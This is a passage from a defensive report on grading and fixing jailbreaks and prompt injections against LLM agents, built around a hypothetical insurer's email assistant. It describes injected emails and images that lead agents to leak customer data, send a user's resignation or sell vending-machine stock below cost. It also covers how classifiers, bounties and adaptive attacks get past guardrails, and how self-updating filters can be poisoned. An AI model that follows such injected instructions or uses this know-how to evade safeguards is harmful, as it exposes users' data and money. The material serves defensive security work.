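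CNAS proposes four measures. Universality, unlocks and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for one reply, a longer conversation or a long task by an agent. Depth would be a useful addition to CJS, because a jailbreak that fails after one reply is of little use to someone who wants an agent to carry out a whole attack.

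Resilient Cyber fears that developers and regulators will each invent their own scale and leave security teams to translate between them. The Frontier Model Forum made some progress towards a shared scale in November 2026, when it proposed a CVSS-style rating that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The Forum's backing could get several large developers to use the same scale. But the Forum's members would be setting the standard for their own models, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave's objection to self-grading would still apply.

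### Rating a weakness in a company's own agent

The CJS scale covers jailbreaks that help people hack. It doesn't cover chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic's classifiers for cyber misuse leave out most fraud. Anthropic also excludes techniques that reveal a model's system prompt, because it publishes its own prompts. A company that puts confidential rules in a system prompt may need to treat the same leak as a serious finding.

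For most companies, the larger omission is prompt injection against their own agents. In the insurer's example, a photo with hidden instructions made the email assistant send out another customer's claim details. This data breach would get CJS-0 because the attack gives nobody new hacking skills, so its capability gain is zero.

The harm from an injection depends mostly on what the agent can reach. The same photo sent to a chatbot that only reads public help pages might produce only a strange answer. Resilient Cyber makes this point about jailbreaks and expects most organisations to skip adjusting a general score for their own circumstances, as they did with CVSS.

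The insurer could start with a short table instead of a formula:

| Rating | What an outsider can do |
| --- | --- |
| Critical | Obtain customers' data or move money without an employee approving it |
| High | Do the same, but only if an employee approves a message or clicks a link |
| Medium | Change what the assistant tells other customers, without obtaining data or money |
| Low | Get an odd or embarrassing reply that only the attacker sees |

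The photo attack is critical because the assistant sends its replies without approval. It keeps that rating despite working in only 6 of 20 attempts, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each email has an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker who sends ten has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting at least one reply with someone else's data. A low success rate matters more when each attempt is expensive or likely to alert someone.

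Whether the technique is public should affect how urgently the insurer acts, but the insurer can record that separately from the rating. If publicity were part of the rating, a secret attack that exposes every customer's file could rank below a well-known attack that exposes only one. The CJS scale has this problem because it adds discoverability to the other scores, although assessors can correct for it by raising the level.

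The rating applies to one version of the assistant with one set of tools. If the insurer requires an employee to approve every reply to a message with an attachment, the photo attack's rating drops to high. If the insurer later lets the assistant approve small claims by itself, a tester should try the attack again, because a successful injection might then move money.

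## Turning red-team findings into fixes

A company can find weaknesses in its own systems by asking employees or contractors to attack them, paying outsiders a bounty for successful attacks, or building software that searches for attacks. It then needs a record of each successful attack that is precise enough for an engineer to repeat it and decide what to change.

### Human and automated attackers

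Human red teamers can notice harms that nobody defined in advance. For example, a tester at the insurer might realise that the assistant's refusal to discuss a claim reveals that the claim exists. Experts can also examine how a whole product fits together. OpenAI has worked with US and British government institutes on such end-to-end tests, with quick feedback so its engineers can fix what the testers find.

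A human red team works slowly, and after testing one version of a system it knows little about the next. A bounty reaches more people with a wider range of ideas, but they concentrate on whatever earns a reward. Automated attackers can make thousands of attempts and repeat the whole search after every update, but they test only the goals and entry points that engineers have set up for them.

### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

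The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser can read web pages, click and type for a user. In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker that searches for prompt injections that work against this agent. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. OpenAI chose this method because a serious attack, such as getting the agent to send money, can take many steps, and only the end result shows whether it worked.

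The search has four steps:

1. The attacker writes a candidate injection, for example the text of an email.
2. A simulator works out how the browser agent would behave if it came across that text.
3. The simulator returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker uses the trace to revise the injection and runs the simulation again, several times over, before it settles on a final version.

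OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning, so an outsider usually sees only whether the agent did what they wanted and can't tell an injection that almost worked from a hopeless one. OpenAI's own attacker has an advantage because it can use the trace to learn from each failure.

In one attack, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to their chief executive instead. OpenAI designed its agents to ask for confirmation before some consequential actions, including sending emails, but the company doesn't say whether the agent asked in this case. If the agent did ask, an attentive user could have stopped the attack.

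OpenAI says the attacker can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that didn't appear in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. The announcement gives no counts or success rates, so it doesn't show how much more the attacker found than people did.

When the attacker discovers a new class of injection, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, prioritizing attacks that still succeed. The training teaches the agent to ignore the injected instructions and continue the user's task. Engineers also study the attack traces for problems outside the model, then adjust the monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's context or other safeguards. OpenAI can add techniques from real attacks to the same process.

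### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) described a more general attacker, which OpenAI trained with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. GPT-Red trains alongside a varied group of defending models. It earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. A defender therefore can't do well by refusing everything, and GPT-Red has to find new attacks as the defenders improve.

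OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on scenarios that GPT-Red had not been trained on. GPT-Red got GPT-5.1 to follow indirect injections in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans did so in 13%. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts each side made, and software can make far more than people can. The cost of each finding would be a more useful comparison for a company choosing how to search for attacks.

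GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed the attack in a simulation, then used it on the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell at that price, and cancelled another customer's order. The test shows that attacks developed on a close copy can work on the real system. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published.

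OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05% of what OpenAI calls GPT-Red's direct injections. One older class of attack, in which injected text imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and now succeeds less than 10% of the time. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary capabilities. The 0.05% figure measures resistance to the same attacker that supplied the training examples, so a different attacker could succeed more often.

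### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic has used bounties to test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples that a model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first bounty. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak worked on. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safeguards.

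Nobody got all ten answers in an estimated 4,720 hours of work, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 for partial successes and surveys. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, so it was far too strict to release. The most successful participants mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they sounded innocent or by getting very long answers that scored points because of their length.

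Anthropic then opened a demonstration of the classifiers to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. Their task was easier than a real attacker's because Anthropic graded answers automatically and left the classifiers unchanged all week.

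In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated version on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved the participants to Claude Opus 4. Later campaigns paid up to $35,000. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare results for four designs. They call an attack high-risk if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions:

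| Design | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Of these, universal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| The same, with a cheaper first check that reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

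The last design had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust, but the counts are too small to separate it from the third design. If the two were equally robust, 198,000 attempts on the last one would still have produced no more than one high-risk attack about 48% of the time. There is much stronger evidence that the last design needs less computing power, about an eighth of what the third design uses.

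Anthropic's standing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its live classifiers, so their findings apply to what customers use. They also sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has fixed. The agreement keeps dangerous techniques away from attackers, but other companies can't learn from them unless Anthropic agrees. Since July 2026, Anthropic has taken reports of hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a separate programme.

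### What a finding must record

An engineer who wasn't present at the test should be able to repeat it from the record. For the insurer's photo attack, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| System and guardrail versions | Assistant 3.2; the model's version; guardrail version 14, blocking above 0.8; claim lookup and email sending switched on |
| Entry point | Photo attached to an email from a stranger |
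| Attacker's goal | Obtain another customer's claim details |
| Attempts and successes | 20 attempts, 6 successes; the guardrail flagged none |
| Consequence | Critical: customer data leaves without an employee's approval |
| Technique tags | LLM01:2026; ATLAS LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| Reproduction test | Stored photo and invented customers; the attack succeeds if a reply contains a planted claim number |

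Software can use the planted claim number to evaluate each attempt, so the team can rerun the test after every update. An auditor can later start from the same record to trace what the team did about the weakness.

Versions and entry points are essential to a red-team finding because success rates vary widely between them. VentureBeat reports that injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

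Safeguards can matter just as much. In Anthropic's browser tests, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A record that names only the model could therefore misstate the attack success rate by a factor of more than five.

The record should also show which layer failed. One report in Anthropic's first bounty initially looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answer, but a software error had let up to 128 more tokens reach the user, so retraining the classifier would not have fixed the problem.

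### Why one success in 100 attempts counts

Suppose an injection works once in 100 attempts. A developer might dismiss that as a fluke, but retries matter here as they did for the photo attack. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a prompt-injection email has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 100 of them has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing, so the weakness belongs in the findings.

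One success in 100 attempts gives only a rough estimate of the attack's true success rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 attempts could be anything from about 3% to more than 99%. When the possible harm is serious, the tester should make several hundred more attempts to narrow the range.

Real attack attempts are often not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

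This is likely because an average rate combines easy and hard targets. If an attack works 10% of the time on one system in ten and never on the rest, its average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts on each system, it will almost certainly have broken the vulnerable ones, but the other 90% will still be safe. The formula therefore works best for repeating one attack on one system, which is what a finding describes, and it can underestimate an adaptive attacker.

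Limiting retries also helps. If the insurer could block the attacker after five attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds would fall to about 5% at p = 0.01. The attacker could write from new addresses, though, and the insurer can only block attempts it notices.

### Choosing a fix

The right fix depends on how far someone can change the attack without breaking it, and on where the harm happens. More than one row of this table can apply to the same finding:

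| What the team learns | Fix | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attack uses a fixed template | Signature | An attacker can reword the template |
| Many variations work | Retrain the classifier on the whole family | Takes longer and may block more harmless messages |
| The model follows the attack, and the company controls its training | Train the model to resist it | The whole model needs testing again |
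| The harm comes from an action | Remove a permission or require confirmation | The system becomes less useful or slower |

The team should consider the fix in the last row first. For example, a rule against selling anything below cost would have prevented GPT-Red's cheap sales regardless of the injection's wording. The other fixes only make the attack less likely to succeed, and experiments on retraining measure by how much.

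Before retraining a classifier, an engineer should check that it receives the information it needs. In tests of Anthropic's first design, attackers got the model to replace chemical names with harmless words. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a classifier given only the answer could misclassify it as text about food flavourings. Anthropic therefore switched to a classifier that reads the question and answer together. Testers found less than half as many high-risk attacks per attempt, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run until later designs reduced the cost.

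### Fixing the photo attack

To find out what kind of fix the photo attack needs, the insurer's tester tries some variations. The results are invented:

| Variation | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- |
| Original photo | 6 of 20 |
| Photo with reworded instructions | 5 of 20 |
| Scanned letter with the original instructions | 7 of 20 |
| Original instructions typed into the email | 0 of 20; the guardrail blocked 19 |

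Version 14 of the guardrail recognises the instructions when they are typed, but it doesn't read text inside images. Rewording the instructions makes little difference, so this is a family of attacks rather than a single one.

A signature can't match the text in the photo because the guardrail never receives that text. Even if the insurer added software to extract text from images, a signature for the original wording would miss the reworded photo. A signature would be worth adding only if attackers began to circulate a version whose wording stayed the same.

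The insurer can extract the text from images and retrain the classifier on many versions of the attack. The training data also needs harmless images that contain instructions, such as a garage's invoice with the line "Please pay by Friday." The team should keep the scanned letters out of the training data and use them to test whether the classifier generalizes beyond its training examples.

**Model training.** The insurer rents its model, so this is up to the developer. It shouldn't leave the assistant exposed while it waits.

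Human confirmation could start the same day, with an employee approving every reply to an email with an attachment. If a fifth of the assistant's 100,000 monthly emails have attachments, employees would have to approve 20,000 replies a month, which takes about 167 hours at 30 seconds each. People who approve hundreds of harmless replies a day will probably stop reading them carefully, so confirmation is better as a temporary measure.

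The insurer can restrict the assistant's permissions by changing the claim lookup to return only claims belonging to the email's verified sender. The assistant then can't retrieve another customer's file, whatever instructions the photo contains. Brokers and relatives who write on a customer's behalf would have to deal with an employee instead.

The insurer should start with approvals, then restrict the lookup and drop the approvals once the restriction has passed its tests. The retrained classifier can follow after the usual release checks. Retraining is still worthwhile because the assistant may gain other tools that an injection could misuse.

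Suppose the tester repeats the attack 200 times after the lookup change. No data leaks, but the assistant still tries to look up the other customer's claim 58 times. The team should close the data-leak finding and keep the injection open as a separate, less serious one. It should also test the lookup by requesting other customers' claims without involving the model. Those requests should all fail, which would be better evidence that the fix works than the model's behaviour in 200 attempts.

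### When red teaming finds nothing

An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no attack exists. If Anthropic had ended its public demonstration after five days, it would have reported that nobody got through all eight questions. The bounty for its third classifier design produced no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues note that expert red teamers outside the bounty found some by using automated tools and substantial effort.

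A result of zero also has a margin of error. The Decoder reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5's browser agent succeeded across 129 test scenarios. Even if those were a random sample of the scenarios the agent will meet in use, the result would be consistent with attacks working in up to about 2.3% of the scenarios it meets. Real attackers look for the scenarios where the agent is weakest rather than choosing at random. In a separate Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against the same model 2.0% of the time.

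Internal attackers may also search in the wrong places. Each of GPT-Red's training environments specifies what the model can control and what counts as success, so training doesn't reward it for finding entry points that the designers left out. Check Point bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode through a permission to open pop-up windows, a flaw that a program limited to rewriting injected text could miss for months.

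A company can reduce this problem by varying who searches and what they know. The insurer could give one tester the full design of its assistant and another only its public email address. It could also add entry points from recent outside reports to its automated tests. When testers find nothing, the team should record the versions, entry points, goals, hours and number of attempts, so the next testers can start with what nobody has tried.

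## Experiments on updating guardrails

Researchers have measured how much an updated guardrail improves and how long the improvement lasts. Updates work very well when the next attacks resemble the old ones, but much less well against an attacker who sets out to beat the new version.

### How quickly a detector goes out of date

Guardrails become less effective because of drift, which is change over time in the attacks or ordinary traffic they receive. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month and then left unchanged missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

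Most of the jailbreaks' dates are simulated. Piet and colleagues took 76 jailbreaks from a website where users voted on which ones worked. For each day they drew ten, favouring those with the most or fastest-growing votes, and paired each with a harmful request. The same few jailbreaks therefore recur often, which probably makes them easier to keep up with than real attacks. The data also leave out attacks that take several messages, and the researchers assume that attackers don't tailor their jailbreaks to the detector.

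### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Piet and colleagues used the detector to label its own training data, which would spare a company the expense of having people label each week's traffic. Each week, the current version sorted the new prompts into jailbreaks and harmless queries. The researchers added those prompts to the training data, treated the labels as correct, and trained the next version on all the data so far.

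At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period, and the retrained one missed 0.3%. Retraining on correct labels instead of the detector's own did no better. The method works because new jailbreaks usually look enough like last month's for the detector to label them correctly. The next version then learns whatever is new about them.

Self-training needs enough human-labelled data at the start, though. When Piet and colleagues gave the detector one week of human labels instead of a month, self-training made it slightly worse. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% without retraining. With correct labels throughout, it caught 99.8%. A team that can label only a little data by hand should probably label the first month's.

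Self-labelling fails when an attack looks nothing like the earlier ones. The detector labels the attack harmless, the attack goes into the training data under that label, and the next version learns the mistake.

### Active monitoring

To catch such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second system, active monitoring, which looks at what a prompt does to the model instead of how it is worded:

1. A moderation tool checks the model's answer, and the process continues only if the answer is harmful.
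2. Another model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request it carries.
3. The system swaps in ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model.
4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a universal jailbreak.

On the 2023 data, monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, with false alarms on 1% of harmless queries. The retrained detector did better. But Piet and colleagues also tried two automated attacks that weren't in the data. Of the prompts that produced harmful answers, the retrained detector caught only 10% for one attack and 14% for the other, while monitoring caught 51% and 79%.

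Monitoring is too slow and costly to run in full on every message, so it is more useful for showing analysts new jailbreaks than for blocking them. An analyst can then add the jailbreak to the detector's training data with the right label. Monitoring would be much less useful for the insurer's email assistant, because a reply that sends one customer's claim details to another can be polite, and a moderation tool that looks for harmful text would let it through at the first step.

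*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a detector that monitors the whole stream of attacks rather than evaluating each prompt separately. It signals when the mix of attacks has changed enough to justify recalibrating the guardrail, and it doesn't require data on whether any of them succeeded. A team could use this signal to decide when to retrain, instead of retraining every week, as Piet and colleagues did.

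### Learning from one example

Self-training needs a steady supply of prompts, but a team often has only one or two examples of a new attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a defence can work with so few examples. Like Cisco's engineers, they assumed that attackers would get past any defence, so they aimed to block each new class of jailbreak soon after it appeared.

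Their method starts by having a language model write many variants of an observed jailbreak, each with a different harmful request. Cisco's system produces its training data in a similar way. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 variants for each of six attack strategies and compared five ways of using them:

| Defence | How it uses the examples | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained filter | Trains an existing classifier on them | Best on both the original and altered attacks |
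| Signatures | A model writes text patterns that match them | Strong on the original attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Similarity classifier | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts | Also much weaker on altered attacks |
| Examples in context | Shows the filter the five most similar attacks before it decides | Lost less ground on altered attacks |
| Defensive suffix | Adds protective text to the user's prompt | Gained little from extra variants |

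Given one example of each strategy, the retrained filter cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks that used the same strategies, and more than 15-fold on altered versions, such as the same trick with a different cipher. Adding 1,000 generated variants per strategy lowered the average share of attacks the filter let through from 12% to about 1.3%.

Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly. The increase may be larger in practice, because the harmless training examples and test queries came from the same public collection of chats. A company whose customers write differently would have to measure the increase on its own traffic.

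### Later systems

For *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), Yang, Fu and colleagues worked with Transurban, a toll-road company that had built a customer assistant. They tested Llama Guard, a widely used filter from Meta, on 100 harmful requests, and it blocked 72% of them. When they disguised the same requests in three ways, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%.

Their own guardrail, AdaptiveGuard, looks for prompts unlike its training data and updates itself when it finds one. It converts each prompt into a list of numbers, f, and measures how far that list is from the average for safe prompts and the average for unsafe ones:

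d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here μ is one of the two averages, and Σ describes how much the training prompts vary in each direction. A difference counts for less in a direction where prompts vary a lot. AdaptiveGuard flags a prompt if its distance to the nearer average exceeds a threshold. In the best-performing version, 99% of training prompts fall below that threshold.

AdaptiveGuard took a median of two updates, each on a single prompt, to reach its best performance on a new type of attack. Llama Guard took a median of four when Yang and colleagues updated it the same way. Across ten attack types, AdaptiveGuard needed between 2 and 38 updates, and encoded text and translation into Zulu were among the slowest for it to learn.

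These updates used only genuine jailbreaks, which a live system couldn't guarantee. The precision that Yang and colleagues report implies that the detector also flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. At that rate, the insurer's 100,000 monthly emails would produce about 3,500 false alarms, and the guardrail would learn to block similar messages unless somebody removed the false alarms from the training data first. A guardrail could also learn to treat all Zulu as dangerous and still pass the test, if none of the harmless prompts were in Zulu. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system at the security company Sangfor that avoids this by also training on harmless text disguised in the same way as the attacks.

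*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) updates a guardrail without retraining. The system stores known jailbreaks, summaries of attack strategies and typical harmful answers, and compares new text with them. When one agent misses a jailbreak in the input but a second agent catches the harmful answer, the system adds the prompt to the store. In a test that began with an empty store, the share of jailbreaks detected in the input rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts.

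The system needed very few examples to learn attacks that follow a fixed template, but did much worse on attacks that reword each prompt. Its feedback depends on the second agent, which is fairly weak. With a full store, the first agent missed 13.7% of the jailbreaks that worked on one target model. The second agent caught only 15.9% of these misses, which are the most serious kind, so the system would not learn from the rest. The system flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, and took almost seven seconds to check an input.

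All these experiments used models that are old by late 2026. Chang and colleagues attacked ChatGLM3-6B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, which they chose because the models' own safeguards are weak, and Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o and two small open models. Newer models refuse many crude jailbreaks without a guardrail, so it may be harder to train a guardrail to catch the attacks that still work on them. Only one of the six strategies in *Rapid Response* takes several messages, whereas some attackers in the Talos logs argued with models over long sessions.

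Automatic updating also gives attackers a new target. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the Rapid Response approach in production, and shows that attackers can corrupt the filter by planting misleading jailbreaks for it to learn from. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training data could make the filter block every harmless message in a chosen format, or miss most jailbreaks that contained a chosen theme. A person should therefore check samples of the generated data before training the filter, and test the filter on many kinds of harmless messages.

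### Attackers who adapt

In the experiments so far, nearly all the attacks were written without regard to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the opposite. They took 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and adapted their attacks to each one:

| Kind of defence | Defences | Attack success rate |
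| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

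MetaSecAlign shows how misleading a fixed test can be. Its original evaluation reported a 2% attack success rate, but the adaptive attack reached 96% on the same benchmark. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together beat all of them, while an automated search beat 69%.

The test conditions favoured the attackers, who could use a lot of computing power. The search against the filters also had access to each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker often can't see. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

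Later tests gave attackers much less to work with and still found large gaps. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) let a small model make up to ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests, and compared the results with those from a fixed set of prompts tried once. The self-reminder in the table is an added note about safety, and spotlighting marks the user's text as data. The layered defence uses both, and has the model reread its answer and withhold it if it looks harmful.

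| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed prompts | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The ten-attempt figures count a request as a success for the attacker if any attempt worked. On Llama, a company choosing between the self-reminder and spotlighting would have seen almost no difference on fixed prompts, but with ten attempts, spotlighting failed about twice as often as the self-reminder.

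Most of the increase came from the attacker trying again. In a sample of 100 requests to Qwen with the layered defence, the attacker succeeded on 48 when it could read the model's replies and 41 when it couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Vaguer refusals would therefore do little to stop it. The layered defence also increased Qwen's refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests from 9.6% to 19.6%.

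*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap for prompt injection. On one small model, the most successful attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average when attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they were adaptive. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises worse results from another team, which tested eight indirect-injection defences and found that adaptive attackers beat each one more than half the time.

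### Why old attacks are a poor test of a fix

The 15-fold cut in *Rapid Response* was measured on altered attacks that the researchers had prepared themselves. No attacker had tried to get around the updated filter after seeing it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who learn how the updates work might design attacks to exploit them.

Piet and colleagues' retrained detector caught more than 99% of the 2023 jailbreaks but at most 14% of the successful prompts from the two unfamiliar attacks. Training a filter on a thousand variants of one strategy makes it much better at detecting that strategy but may not help it detect a new one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* likewise found that training on generated attacks is brittle when the examples don't cover a variety of strategies.

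Attacks that beat one system also often fail on another. Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and replayed each one once on Llama behind the same defence, and only 7% succeeded. However, a new attacker with ten attempts beat three of Llama's four configurations far more often than that. A company that changes its model and reruns its old attacks could easily mistake a lower success rate for an improvement in security.

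If the insurer retrains its classifier on the photo attack and the new version blocks 198 of 200 variants, that is good evidence that the insurer has fixed that attack. To estimate how the classifier would handle a new technique, the team could leave one technique out of the training data, test on it, and repeat this for every technique in its library. If the classifier blocks an average of only 90 of 200 attacks when it hasn't seen the technique, the team should expect the next new technique to get through more than half the time.

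The team should also give a tester a day or two to attack the new version, with permission to change the attack after each failure, and treat any success as its next finding. This needn't be expensive, since Bayoumi and colleagues ran all eight of their ten-attempt tests in about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card.

Training against an attacker that keeps improving, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, should produce more general resistance than training on a fixed collection of attacks. Nasr and colleagues note that in research on image classifiers, only this kind of training gave meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack used in the training.

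### Fast updates or limited permissions

These results have led to two kinds of advice. OpenAI argues that finding and fixing attacks quickly makes them harder and more expensive to carry out. Peng and colleagues similarly argue that a developer who sees a new jailbreak early enough can block it before it does much harm. OWASP and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre tell organisations to assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model, and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

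The adaptive tests don't refute fast updating, though they are often cited against it. Nasr and colleagues attacked fixed versions of each defence and didn't try to measure the resources an attack required. They showed that a persistent attacker can beat the current version, which Peng and colleagues already assume. Peng and colleagues' argument depends on how long the attacker needs and whether the developer notices in time.

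*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), a preprint from the AI Security Institute, reports that an automated attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers cost $330 and required 660,000 queries to develop. The same method cost $210 and required 800,000 queries against the input classifier for GPT-5. If Anthropic updated its classifiers every week, and each update forced the attacker to start again, a year of access would cost about $17,000 and require 34 million queries. Many criminal groups could afford that. The number of queries is a bigger obstacle, because hundreds of thousands of attempts give the company many chances to notice the attack and close the accounts. Frequent updates would therefore help mainly by making attackers risk detection more often, and only if the company monitors for such attacks.

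The evidence for limits outside the model is stronger, though narrower. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks from a program that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. The only defence that held was a check in ordinary application code, which inspected each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret with their default safety settings, so the weakness isn't confined to small or old models. Such a check is easiest to write when the application knows exactly which text to block, and it would be much harder to write one that recognises every harmful answer.

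For an agent with tools, updates and limits work well together because updates lower the chance that an attack succeeds, and limits reduce the damage when it does. Suppose an update cuts the success rate of the insurer's photo attack from 30% to 2%. An attacker who sends 100 independent emails still has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one reply with another customer's data. The restricted claim lookup prevents that leak however many emails the attacker sends. But it doesn't stop an injection that makes the assistant give customers false advice, so the insurer still needs the update.

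Limits also allow fast updating to work. Peng and colleagues say fast updating suits cases where each failure does little harm, but may not be enough where a single harmful output can do a lot. A company that limits the damage from one successful attack has time to find the attack and train against it.

Jailbreaks of a plain chatbot are harder to defend against, because the text itself is dangerous and there may be no tool to take away. The provider has to rely on the model's training, filters on questions and answers, and control over who has access. For most misuse, such as writing scam emails, quick updates can still prevent much of the harm. But one good answer might be enough to help someone build a biological weapon, and an update the next day would come too late.

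People disagree mainly over how much an agent should be allowed to do. A browser agent is useful because it reads pages from strangers and acts in the user's accounts, and strict limits would remove much of what people want from it. The adaptive tests suggest that a falling attack success rate is a poor reason for a vendor to keep those abilities when a mistake can't be undone, because a low rate on last month's attacks is weak evidence of how the agent will handle next month's.

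If the insurer wants its assistant to approve small claims, it should first decide how much it could afford to lose if every guardrail failed. It might cap automatic payments at £200 a claim and £2,000 a day, and have the payment software enforce both limits. It can use guardrail updates to keep losses well below those limits, but it shouldn't treat a new classifier's good test results as a reason to raise them.

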